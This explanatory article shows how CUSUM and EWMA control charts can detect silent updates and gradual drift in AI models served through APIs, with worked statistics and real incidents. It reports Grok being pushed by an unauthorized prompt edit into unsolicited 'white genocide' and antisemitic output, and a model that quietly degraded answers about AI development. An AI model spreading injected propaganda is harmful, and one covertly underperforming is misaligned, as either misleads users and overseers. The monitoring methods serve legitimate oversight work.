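# CUSUM and EWMA charts for detecting silent updates and gradual drift in AI models served through an API

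## What can change behind an API, and why is it hard to notice?

CUSUM (cumulative sum) and EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) charts are tools of statistical process control, which factories use to check whether a production line still behaves as it used to. Both combine each new measurement with earlier ones and raise an alarm when the result passes a set limit. Engineers use them to find small, lasting shifts that no single measurement would reveal. Statisticians now propose the same approach for AI models that customers access through an API and cannot inspect. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats the trustworthy deployment of such models as a process control problem.

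A hosted model is an AI model that users can reach only through a provider's API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Each request contains a prompt, a few settings and the name of a model. The provider's servers run the model and send back text. An endpoint is one named model at one provider. Users don't have access to the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, so they have little information about the model beyond its name and its answers.

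### What a version name covers

Some model names are pinned, meaning the provider promises to keep the same model behind them. Others are aliases, which the provider moves to a newer version when one comes out. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *The next generation of Claude Models*, models with the same snapshot date in their names are identical and do not change, while aliases move to each new snapshot.

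*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin, and two published a list of the dated version each alias currently pointed to. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Customers could learn about those releases from DeepSeek's release notes. In a silent update, the provider changes what an endpoint serves without announcing it or changing the name.

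Customers who request a pinned model name must still trust the provider to serve the same model. The API's reply usually repeats the name, but the provider fills in that field. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way at any of the nine companies to check that the weights, system prompt and filters in use match those the company evaluated. They also looked at seven hosts, companies that run models, often built by others, on their own infrastructure. One host, Replicate, labels each deployment with a hash of its contents, so that a customer can later confirm that the same artifact is running. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent elsewhere.

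### What sits behind the name

The provider can change the weights, most often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. It can also quantize them, or store them at lower precision, which saves memory and money but can change the model's answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used. It served OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, while Groq served the same weights without stating the precision.

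A model's output depends on more than its weights. The system prompt is text that the operator places before every user's message. Classifiers screen requests and answers. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not, so the same model behaves differently on the two services. Output can also depend on the serving software and on the routing that decides which server handles each request. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of graphics processor and compiler optimizations among the things that can affect a model's output.

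Providers have ordinary reasons to change all of this, such as responding to new jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) and improving speed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, add that some might quietly switch to a lighter model at peak hours, though they don't claim to have found a provider doing so. Anthropic has denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, but it has degraded its models by accident.

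### Two documented episodes

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded some of the answers from its Claude models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the company's own account, dates the first fault to August 5, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The second fault, a misconfiguration introduced on August 25, gave high probability to tokens (the words or word fragments a model produces one at a time) that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers. The third was a compiler bug, exposed by a code change the same day, that sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

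The routing fault ran for thirty days before Anthropic corrected the logic on September 4. Anthropic detected the problem largely through users' complaints, and in its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. Complaints had jumped on August 29, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

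McAllister gives several reasons why Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation. They were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. They did not run continuously on the production systems where the faults were. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler bug was also intermittent, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic missed the degradation despite having full access to its own servers, and an outside customer has much less information.

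The other episode concerns Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours that day, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) described. The company said that whoever made the change had bypassed its code review for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorized edit for an incident in February. In July, xAI removed another directive after Grok produced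 antisemitic posts, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. Grok on X is a chatbot, not an API endpoint, but the same kind of edit could be made behind an API.

Those Grok answers were so strange that people noticed within hours, but most prompt changes have less obvious effects. In April 2026, Anthropic traced a month of complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three product changes, including an instruction in the system prompt to give shorter answers. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop. The early complaints had been hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The API was unaffected, so a customer monitoring the model directly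 through the API would correctly have detected no change.

### The shape of a change

How hard a change is to detect depends on its size and how it unfolds over time. In a step change, the measured level moves once and stays there, as when a provider points an alias at a new model. In gradual drift, or a ramp, the level moves over many measurements. A provider can turn a step into a ramp by moving traffic to a new version a few percent at a time. The average answer then changes slowly, even though each request goes to either the old version or the new one.

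When a dip is brief, methods that accumulate evidence over days have little to accumulate. The May incident with Grok lasted a few hours, so an hourly monitor would have collected a handful of abnormal readings, and a daily one might have collected none.

The remaining shape is a change that reaches only some requests, and here the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose that the mean score of ordinary requests is $\mu$, that a fraction $p$ of requests is affected, and that their mean moves by $d$. The overall mean becomes

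$$(1-p)\mu + p(\mu + d) = \mu + pd,$$

so it moves by $p$ times $d$. The table applies this to some real values of $p$, on the invented assumption that affected requests lose 50 percentage points of accuracy.

| Share of requests affected | Value of $p$ | Fall in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 routing fault, from August 5, 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4 points |
| The same fault in its worst hour | 16% | 8 points |
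| The same fault on Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 0.09 points |
| Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 0.03% | 0.015 points |

If a monitor sends 100 questions a day, each with an 80% chance of a correct answer, chance alone gives its daily score a standard deviation of 4 points. That is ten times the drop that the routing fault would have caused in its first weeks. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.4 points, the size of that drop, would take 10,000 questions a day.

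The last row concerns Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wrote in the system card, the safety document released with the model, that the model would quietly give worse answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to a passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, this was not strictly a silent update, but users could not tell when it applied. After an outcry, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible (Willison, 2026).

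The formula also assumes that the monitor's requests are a fair sample of everyone's, and often they aren't. A monitor with no questions about AI development would have had a $p$ of zero for Fable's hidden limits, however many requests it sent. Anthropic's faulty routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages would probably go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A monitor whose requests stuck to one server could have encountered the fault far more often than the average figure implies, or not at all.

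### Why one odd answer proves nothing

Language models usually answer at random, by design. At each position the model computes a number $z_i$, a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The software then draws the next token with probability

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. Take two candidate tokens whose logits differ by 2. At $T=1$ the likelier one comes up 88% of the time. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 raises that to 98%, and at $T=2$ it falls to 73%. As $T$ approaches zero the top token should always win, though in practice small numerical differences between identical requests leave some variation even then.

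A strange answer may therefore be an unlikely draw from an unchanged model. If a monitor sends 100 prompts a day and each has a 1% chance of producing an odd reply, it will receive at least one odd reply on 63% of days. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a database function, and its code passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change, and it may have been. But they also found that identical prompts could pass every check in one run and fail in another, so chance is an equally good explanation. Distinguishing a real change from chance takes many answers and a rule for weighing them.

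### Alarms, true and false

To apply such a rule, an analyst reduces the model's answers to numbers. For example, the analyst might send the same 100 questions to an endpoint every day and record the share answered correctly. These daily or hourly numbers form the score stream. The analyst learns what is normal from the first part of the stream, called the baseline period. The stream is in control as long as its distribution has not changed since then.

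In Xie's notation, the scores are $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$, and the alarm comes at the first time $t$ when a statistic $W_t$, computed from the scores so far, exceeds a threshold $b$. An alarm while the stream is still in control is a false alarm. The average run length (ARL0) is the mean number of measurements before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Detection delay is the number of measurements between a real change and the alarm. For a given method, raising $b$ makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. A good method has a short delay at a given ARL0.

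Comparing each day's score with the baseline using an ordinary significance test at the usual 5% level produces too many false alarms. When nothing has changed, each test still has a one in twenty chance of a false positive. If the daily results are independent, the average wait for the first false alarm (ARL0) is $1/0.05 = 20$ days. The chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Over a year, the analyst would investigate about 18 changes that never happened. With hourly testing, a false alarm would come every 20 hours on average.

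A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. If the scores follow a normal distribution, raising an alarm only when a score is more than three standard deviations from the baseline mean increases ARL0 to about 370 days. But if the model gets worse by one standard deviation, or 4 points on the 100-question monitor, each day's score has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit, and the average wait for an alarm is 44 days. At the 5% level, it would be about 6 days. The stricter test is slow because it uses each day's score separately. Three weeks of scores that are all slightly low would be strong evidence together, but the test doesn't combine them.

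CUSUM and EWMA charts combine evidence from past and current measurements. The textbook versions guarantee an ARL0, the average number of measurements before a false alarm, by assuming that the analyst knows the in-control distribution exactly and that measurements are independent. A customer of a hosted model can only estimate that distribution from a limited baseline period. Xie also suggests that, for streams of interactions with a language model, it may be more relevant to treat each score as dependent on earlier ones.

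## How do CUSUM and EWMA charts work, and why do they catch small shifts?

Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924, and his design is still the simplest. The analyst first puts every measurement $x_t$ on a common scale,

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the stream while it is in control. The chart raises an alarm when $z_t$ rises above 3 or falls below −3. On the 100-question monitor, with its mean of 80 and standard deviation of 4, a day with 74 correct answers has $z_t = -1.5$ and passes. A day with 67 has $z_t = -3.25$ and triggers an alarm.

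Shewhart's chart judges each day alone, so nine days in a row at −1.5 would also pass. But the average of nine independent values has a standard deviation of one third, so an average of −1.5 is 4.5 standard deviations below the baseline. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call this weakness "information loss". They also note that, for a given false-alarm rate, a version of the chart based on likelihoods has the best possible chance of detecting a change on the measurement where it happens.

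Averaging over a fixed window, such as nine days, would recover some of the lost information. But the analyst would have to choose the window's length without knowing how large the change will be or when it will start. A long window delays detection of a large shift, and a short window leaves too much noise to detect a small shift.

### Page's cumulative sum

E. S. Page's CUSUM chart, published in 1954, avoids a fixed window. It starts from $S_0 = 0$ and updates one number:

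$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k).$$

The alarm sounds when $S_t$ reaches the threshold $h$. On this scale, $h$ and the allowance $k$ are both in standard deviations. The formula detects a rise in the mean. To detect a fall, the analyst runs a second sum with $-z_t$ in place of $z_t$. A two-sided chart runs both sums together.

While the stream is in control, $z_t$ averages zero, so the allowance pulls the sum down by $k$ per measurement and it rarely gets far from zero. If the mean then rises by more than $k$, the sum tends to increase. With $k = 0.5$ and a rise of one standard deviation, the sum gains half a unit per measurement on average and takes roughly ten measurements to reach 5. Restarting at zero prevents a long quiet period from driving the sum far below zero, which would delay the alarm when the model later deteriorates.

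### Where the allowance comes from

Page devised the chart heuristically, but the same formula follows from a likelihood ratio. Suppose that $z_t$ has a normal distribution with variance 1, and that its mean moves from 0 to $\delta$ when the change happens. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the probability densities before and after. A single measurement then favours "after" over "before" by

$$\ell(z_t) = \log\frac{f_1(z_t)}{f_0(z_t)} = \frac{z_t^2 - (z_t-\delta)^2}{2} = \delta\left(z_t - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

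This is positive when $z_t$ lies closer to $\delta$ than to 0. For independent measurements, the logarithms add up. If the analyst knew the change had come just after measurement $j$, the evidence for it would be the sum of $\ell(z_i)$ from $j+1$ to the present. Since the date is unknown, the analyst takes the largest of these sums over all possible dates:

$$W_t = \max_{0 \le j \le t}\; \sum_{i=j+1}^{t} \ell(z_i).$$

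The choice $j = t$, meaning that nothing has changed yet, gives an empty sum of zero, so $W_t$ never goes below zero. There is no need to recompute all the sums every day, because $W_t = \max(0, W_{t-1} + \ell(z_t))$. Dividing by $\delta$ turns this into Page's formula with

$$k = \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

The allowance is therefore half the shift the analyst most wants to detect. A chart with $k = 0.5$ is tuned to detect a shift of one standard deviation, or 4 points on the 100-question monitor. A sum of 5 then means the data are about 148 ($e^5$) times as likely if a shift of that size began on the best-fitting date as if nothing changed. The odds of a false alarm are not 1 in 148, though, because the chart picks the best of many dates and repeats the search at every measurement.

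### A short series by hand

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, use nineteen simulated values to illustrate how such charts behave. The first ten have a mean of zero, and the remaining nine have a mean about one standard deviation higher. They could be a hosted model's daily error rates, measured in standard deviations above the baseline. Here is the upper CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, up to its alarm:

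| $t$ | $z_t$ | $S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 13 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
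| 15 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the sixth measurement after the change. That is quicker than usual for a shift of this size, because those six values happened to average 1.35. The largest value in the series is 2.6, so Shewhart's chart raises no alarm.

The table also gives an estimate of when the change happened. The sum was last at zero at measurement 10, so the best-fitting date is just after that measurement, which is correct here. After an alarm, a customer could compare that date with the provider's release notes.

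### How long the alarm takes

A chart's settings determine how long it runs, on average, before an alarm. David Siegmund published a convenient approximation in 1985. For a one-sided CUSUM whose measurements have had a mean of $\delta$ from the start, the average number of measurements before an alarm is about

$$\text{ARL}(\delta) \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \delta - k, \quad b = h + 1.166.$$

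When $\Delta = 0$, the value is $b^2$. The formula treats the sum as a continuous random path, but the real sum moves in jumps and overshoots its boundaries. The added 1.166 corrects for this.

Take $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, so that $b = 6.166$. With no change, $\delta = 0$ and $\Delta = -0.5$, and the formula gives

$$\text{ARL0} \approx \frac{e^{6.166} - 6.166 - 1}{0.5} \approx \frac{476.3 - 7.2}{0.5} \approx 938.$$

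After a shift of one standard deviation, $\Delta = +0.5$ and the average delay is

$$\frac{e^{-6.166} + 6.166 - 1}{0.5} \approx 10.3.$$

Published tables agree closely with the formula. The next table compares the formula with the one-sided run lengths in *XCHART Statement*, a 1999 manual page for the SAS statistics software. SAS uses a more exact numerical method. The last column has the figures that JMP, another statistics package, publishes for a Shewhart chart with three-sigma limits (three standard deviations from the mean).

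| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM, Siegmund's formula | CUSUM, SAS | Shewhart, JMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 938 | 930.89 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 141.9 | 141.69 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 38.01 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 10.38 | 43.96 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.01 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.57 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.01 | 1.19 |

The formula is off by less than 1% for no shift and for shifts up to one standard deviation, but by 14% for a shift of four. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) similarly warn in *Beyond boundaries* that, in a related testing problem, Siegmund's approximations are accurate enough only if the two means are fairly close together. For $k = 0.25$ and $h = 6$, SAS's one-sided table lists an ARL0 of 350.80, which looks like a misprint for 250.80. The formula gives 251, and the two-sided table lists 125.40, which is half of 250.80.

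The first row of the comparison slightly overstates the CUSUM's advantage, because the Shewhart chart watches for changes in both directions and the CUSUM column covers only rises. Adding a second sum for falls doubles the rate of false alarms, which halves the ARL0 to 465. The two-sided CUSUM still has fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart, and it detects a one-sigma shift in about 10 measurements instead of 44. Widening the Shewhart limits to 3.09 sigma to raise the ARL0 to 500 increases that chart's delay to 54.6 measurements, according to Lucas and Saccucci's tables. The Shewhart chart is faster only for shifts of about three standard deviations or more.

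Raising the CUSUM's threshold $h$ increases the average time between false alarms roughly exponentially, but increases the delay in detecting a real shift only about linearly. In SAS's table for $k = 0.5$, raising $h$ from 4 to 5 to 6 lengthens the ARL0 from 335 to 931 to 2,553, while the delay for a one-sigma shift grows from 8.4 to 10.4 to 12.4. Each extra unit of threshold makes false alarms almost three times rarer and adds two measurements to the delay.

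ARL0 is the average wait for a false alarm, so a false alarm can come much earlier. Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2019) point out in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* that ARL0 does not limit the chance of a false alarm at any particular time. For independent measurements and a high threshold, the wait roughly follows an exponential distribution. A chart updated daily with an ARL0 of 465 would then have about a 6% chance of a false alarm in its first 30 days and a 54% chance within a year.

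### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

For its own target shift, no other rule can beat the CUSUM, provided that several conditions hold. The proof took two steps. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, set up the problem, much of his early work on it having grown out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He considered every rule whose ARL0 is at least some number $\gamma$ and asked which of them has the shortest worst-case delay. If $T$ is the time of the alarm and the change comes at measurement $n$, that delay is

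$$\sup_{n}\; \operatorname{ess\,sup}\; E_n\!\left[(T - n + 1)^+ \mid X_1, \ldots, X_{n-1}\right].$$

The expression averages the delay over what happens after the change, but takes the worst case over when the change occurs and over all the measurements before it. For a CUSUM, the worst case is when the sum is at zero as the change occurs. SAS's table assumes the sum starts at zero, so its figure of 10.38 is the worst-case average delay for a one-sigma shift.

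Lorden proved that as $\gamma$ grows, no rule can do better than a delay of about

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{D}, \qquad D = E_1[\ell(X)],$$

and that the CUSUM reaches this limit. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one measurement supplies after the change. For a normal mean it equals $\delta^2/2$, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. The expression is a poor guide to actual delays, since for $\gamma = 931$ and $\delta = 1$ it gives 13.7 measurements, more than the CUSUM needs. It becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare.

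Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay at every value of $\gamma$, not only in that limit. So if a stream satisfies the theorem's conditions and the target is a one-sigma rise, no rule with an ARL0 of at least 931 can have a worst-case average delay below 10.38 measurements.

That result also limits what any daily score can reveal. The assumed drop of 0.4 points in the early weeks of Anthropic's routing fault is a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation on the 100-question monitor. A CUSUM tuned to this shift, with $k = 0.05$ and $h$ near 19.2, would have an ARL0 of about 930 days. By Siegmund's formula, it would take about 234 days to raise the alarm, but the fault lasted only thirty days.

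The theorem holds only under strict conditions:

- The analyst knows the distribution before the change exactly, including its standard deviation.
- The analyst also knows the distribution after the change, and so the size of the shift.
- The measurements are independent of each other, before and after the change.
- The distribution changes once, in a single step, and stays changed.
- "Best" means the shortest worst-case delay for a given ARL0.

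The last condition is the choice of criterion. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder one that takes the worst date for the change but averages over the measurements before it. Under this criterion, as Xie, Zou and colleagues explain, the CUSUM is optimal only in the limit as false alarms become rare. The other conditions are factual, and a hosted model can violate all of them. A chart may still work well when they fail, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is optimal. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) claims no optimality for its rules because they use an approximation of the likelihood ratio, and it makes no claims for dependent data. E-detectors, a newer family of methods, forgo the exact likelihood ratio to provide guarantees that hold across many distributions.

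### When the shift is not the expected size

Analysts rarely know in advance how far a silent update will move a score. SAS's table shows how much a wrong guess hurts a chart's performance. The three one-sided charts below have similar ARL0s, though the middle one is somewhat stricter.

| Allowance and threshold | Tuned to a shift of | ARL0 | Delay at 0.5 | Delay at 1 | Delay at 2 | Delay at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
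| $k=0.25$, $h=8$ | 0.5 | 737 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | 1 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| $k=1$, $h=2.5$ | 2 | 716 | 68.2 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Overestimating the size of a shift delays detection more than underestimating it. If an analyst tunes the chart for a shift of two standard deviations and the actual shift is half a standard deviation, detection takes 68 measurements instead of 29. Tuning for half a standard deviation when the actual shift is two adds only about two measurements.

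A shift smaller than the allowance takes even longer to detect. The sum still tends to fall after the change, so only a run of chance highs can carry it to the threshold. With $k = 0.5$ and a shift of 0.25, the delay is 142 measurements at $h = 5$ and 251 at $h = 6$. Raising the threshold now multiplies the delay, much as it multiplies the ARL0, instead of adding a fixed number of measurements.

An analyst with no target in mind can maximize over the size of the shift as well as its date. For a normal mean, this generalized likelihood ratio statistic is

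$$G_t = \max_{0 \le j < t}\; \frac{\left(\sum_{i=j+1}^{t} z_i\right)^2}{2(t-j)}.$$

In the worked series, measurements 11 to 16 add up to 8.1, so $G_{16} = 8.1^2/12 \approx 5.5$, compared with 5.1 for the CUSUM. The wider search makes a high value more likely to occur by chance, so this chart needs a higher threshold for the same ARL0. Xie, Zou and colleagues say its main drawback is computation, since in general the analyst must go back over old data at every step. The extra computation hardly matters with one score a day.

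Gradual drift shifts the mean by a growing amount, and a CUSUM starts to climb steadily only once the mean has moved by more than $k$. Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, provides R functions for computing run lengths under such drift. Drift can be even harder to detect with charts that update their baseline, such as the Page-Hinkley test, because the baseline can follow the drift.

### Roberts's moving average

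S. W. Roberts introduced the EWMA chart in 1959, as the "geometric moving average" chart, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. Its recursion is

$$E_t = \lambda z_t + (1-\lambda)E_{t-1}, \qquad E_0 = 0,$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is above 0 and at most 1. Writing the recursion out shows that a measurement $j$ steps old carries weight $\lambda(1-\lambda)^j$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the newest value counts for 25%, the one before for about 19% and the one before that for 14%.

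To set the limits, the analyst needs the variance of the plotted value. For independent measurements with variance 1, it is the sum of the squared weights, a geometric series:

$$\operatorname{Var}(E_t) = \lambda^2\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}(1-\lambda)^{2j} = \frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right].$$

The alarm sounds when $E_t$ moves more than $L$ of its own standard deviations from zero. The bracket approaches 1 as measurements accumulate, so the limits start narrow and widen towards

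$$\pm L\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}.$$

SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* mentions that some authors use the final, constant limits from the first measurement on. This is simpler but makes the chart less sensitive at the start, especially when $\lambda$ is small.

For their nineteen values, Lucas and Saccucci chose $\lambda = 0.25$ and $L = 3$, which gives constant limits of ±1.134 and an ARL0 of 500. The EWMA is 0.887 at measurement 15. The next value is 2.0, so $E_{16} = 0.25 \times 2.0 + 0.75 \times 0.887 \approx 1.17$. This is above the upper limit of 1.134, so the EWMA chart signals at measurement 16, as the CUSUM chart does.

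After a shift, a CUSUM keeps climbing, but an EWMA levels off at the size of the shift because it is an average. Detecting small shifts therefore calls for narrow limits, which a small $\lambda$ makes possible by averaging away more noise. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and an ARL0 of 500, the limits are ±0.42 standard deviations, so even a shift of half a standard deviation eventually carries the average past them. However, an EWMA with a small $\lambda$ responds slowly to large shifts, as Lucas and Saccucci's run lengths show. Every chart below has an ARL0 of 500, and the EWMA with $\lambda = 1$ is Shewhart's chart.

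| Shift, in standard deviations | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.25$ | $\lambda=0.10$ | $\lambda=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 374 | 170 | 106 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 48.2 | 31.3 | 28.8 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 7.26 | 3.61 | 4.36 | 5.23 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 2.26 | 2.87 | 3.50 |

Lucas and Saccucci recommend choosing the ARL0 and the size of shift to detect quickly, looking up the best $\lambda$, and then checking the delays for other shifts. For an ARL0 of 500, the best $\lambda$ is 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, between 0.12 and 0.15 for a shift of one, and about 0.36 for a shift of two.

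### Choosing between them

The two charts perform almost equally well. Lucas and Saccucci matched an EWMA with $\lambda = 0.133$ to the two-sided CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, so that both had an ARL0 of 465. Starting from zero, the EWMA took 33.3 measurements on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and the CUSUM took 38.0. For a shift of one standard deviation the figures were 10.1 and 10.4, and for two they were 4.04 and 4.01. Lucas and Saccucci saw little practical difference and suggested that an organization already using one chart should keep it.

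Detection times measured from zero understate how slow the EWMA can be. If a model's quality drops just after a run of days that were unusually good by chance, the EWMA starts on the wrong side of zero and takes longer to reach the limit. With the limits of ±0.76 in the comparison above, if the mean moves to 1 and the EWMA follows its average path, it reaches the upper limit in about 10 measurements from zero, but in about 14 from the lower limit. Lucas and Saccucci's exact calculation of this worst case gives 13.3 measurements for a one-sigma shift and 6.25 for a two-sigma shift. The CUSUM's worst cases are shorter, at 10.4 and 4.0 measurements, because it restarts at zero instead of falling below it.

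Lucas and Saccucci consider this situation highly unlikely. When they averaged over the EWMA's usual positions, the delay for a one-sigma shift was 9.84 measurements, compared with 9.62 for the CUSUM. The worst case matters more to a customer who suspects that a provider might time a change to avoid detection.

A common remedy is to add Shewhart limits, which also trigger an alarm when a single measurement is extreme enough. This speeds up either chart's response to large shifts. The added limits should be wider than three standard deviations, or they will cause most of the false alarms. For an EWMA with an ARL0 of 500, Lucas and Saccucci suggest limits between 4.0 and 4.5 standard deviations. On its own, a limit of 4 would produce a false alarm about once in 15,800 normally distributed measurements.

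The extra limits cause false alarms if the stream contains occasional outliers that don't reflect a change in the model, such as a day when network failures spoil half the answers. For such streams, Lucas and Saccucci describe a rule that leaves a single value beyond four standard deviations out of the EWMA but treats two in a row as an alarm. They advise against using the rule routinely, since outliers are themselves a sign of trouble that someone should investigate.

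The analyst can also give a CUSUM a head start by starting each sum at half its threshold instead of zero. This helps if the process is already off target when monitoring begins or if a repair after an alarm has failed. For the two-sided CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, a head start cuts the delay for a one-sigma shift from 10.4 to 6.35 measurements when the shift is present from the start, but it also lowers the ARL0 from 465 to 430.

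An analyst can also do without either chart by taking larger samples. With 900 questions a day instead of 100, the standard deviation falls from 4 points to 1.33, so a 4-point drop becomes a three-sigma shift, which Shewhart's chart detects in two days on average. This uses 1,800 questions, while the CUSUM takes ten days but uses about 1,000. Lucas and Saccucci say there is little need for anything beyond Shewhart's chart if sampling is the only source of noise and the sample size is unrestricted. But they add that in many chemical processes the level itself also varies between samples. If a hosted model's accuracy likewise varies from day to day, asking more questions on the same day will not remove that variation, and detecting a small shift still requires combining results across days.

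## Which measurement of the model's output should be charted?

Both charts work in standard deviations, so the same change in a model can look large or small depending on which score the analyst plots. If a change moves the score's mean by $\Delta$ and the score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the shift on the chart is

$$\delta = \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}.$$

A useful score responds strongly to changes in the model, has little noise, and costs little to collect. The choice matters because doubling a small $\delta$ cuts the detection delay by well over half. However, a score can move when nothing users care about has changed.

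### Pass rates and refusal rates

The most obvious score is a pass rate, the share of benchmark questions that the model answers correctly. If each of $n$ answers is correct with probability $p$, the pass rate has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a fall of $\Delta$ to be worth one standard deviation, each score therefore needs

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

questions. At 80% accuracy, that is 100 questions for a fall of 4 points, 400 for 2 points and 1,600 for 1 point.

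Changes of one or two points in accuracy are realistic. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) tested commercial APIs for speech recognition, sentiment analysis and facial emotion recognition on the same datasets in spring 2020 and a year later. Accuracy moved by more than one point in 12 of 36 combinations of API and dataset, mostly by one to three points.

An analyst can reduce the noise by asking the same questions every day. For a fixed set of $n$ questions, the variance of the pass rate is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the chance of a correct answer to question $i$. Suppose a model always gets 70 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and is right half the time on the other 20. Its average is 80%, and only the 20 uncertain questions add noise, so the standard deviation is 2.2 points, compared with 4 if the questions were drawn at random each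 day.

An overall pass rate can also hide a change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. When IBM's speech API lost 7 points on a set of spoken digits, Chen and colleagues broke the errors down by digit and found that much of the loss came from transcribing "four" as "five". Chishti and colleagues report that tests for particular categories of risk can uncover regressions that don't show up in overall metrics. But each category needs its own questions and its own chart. Ten independent charts, each with an ARL0 of 930 days, would together produce a false alarm about every 93 days.

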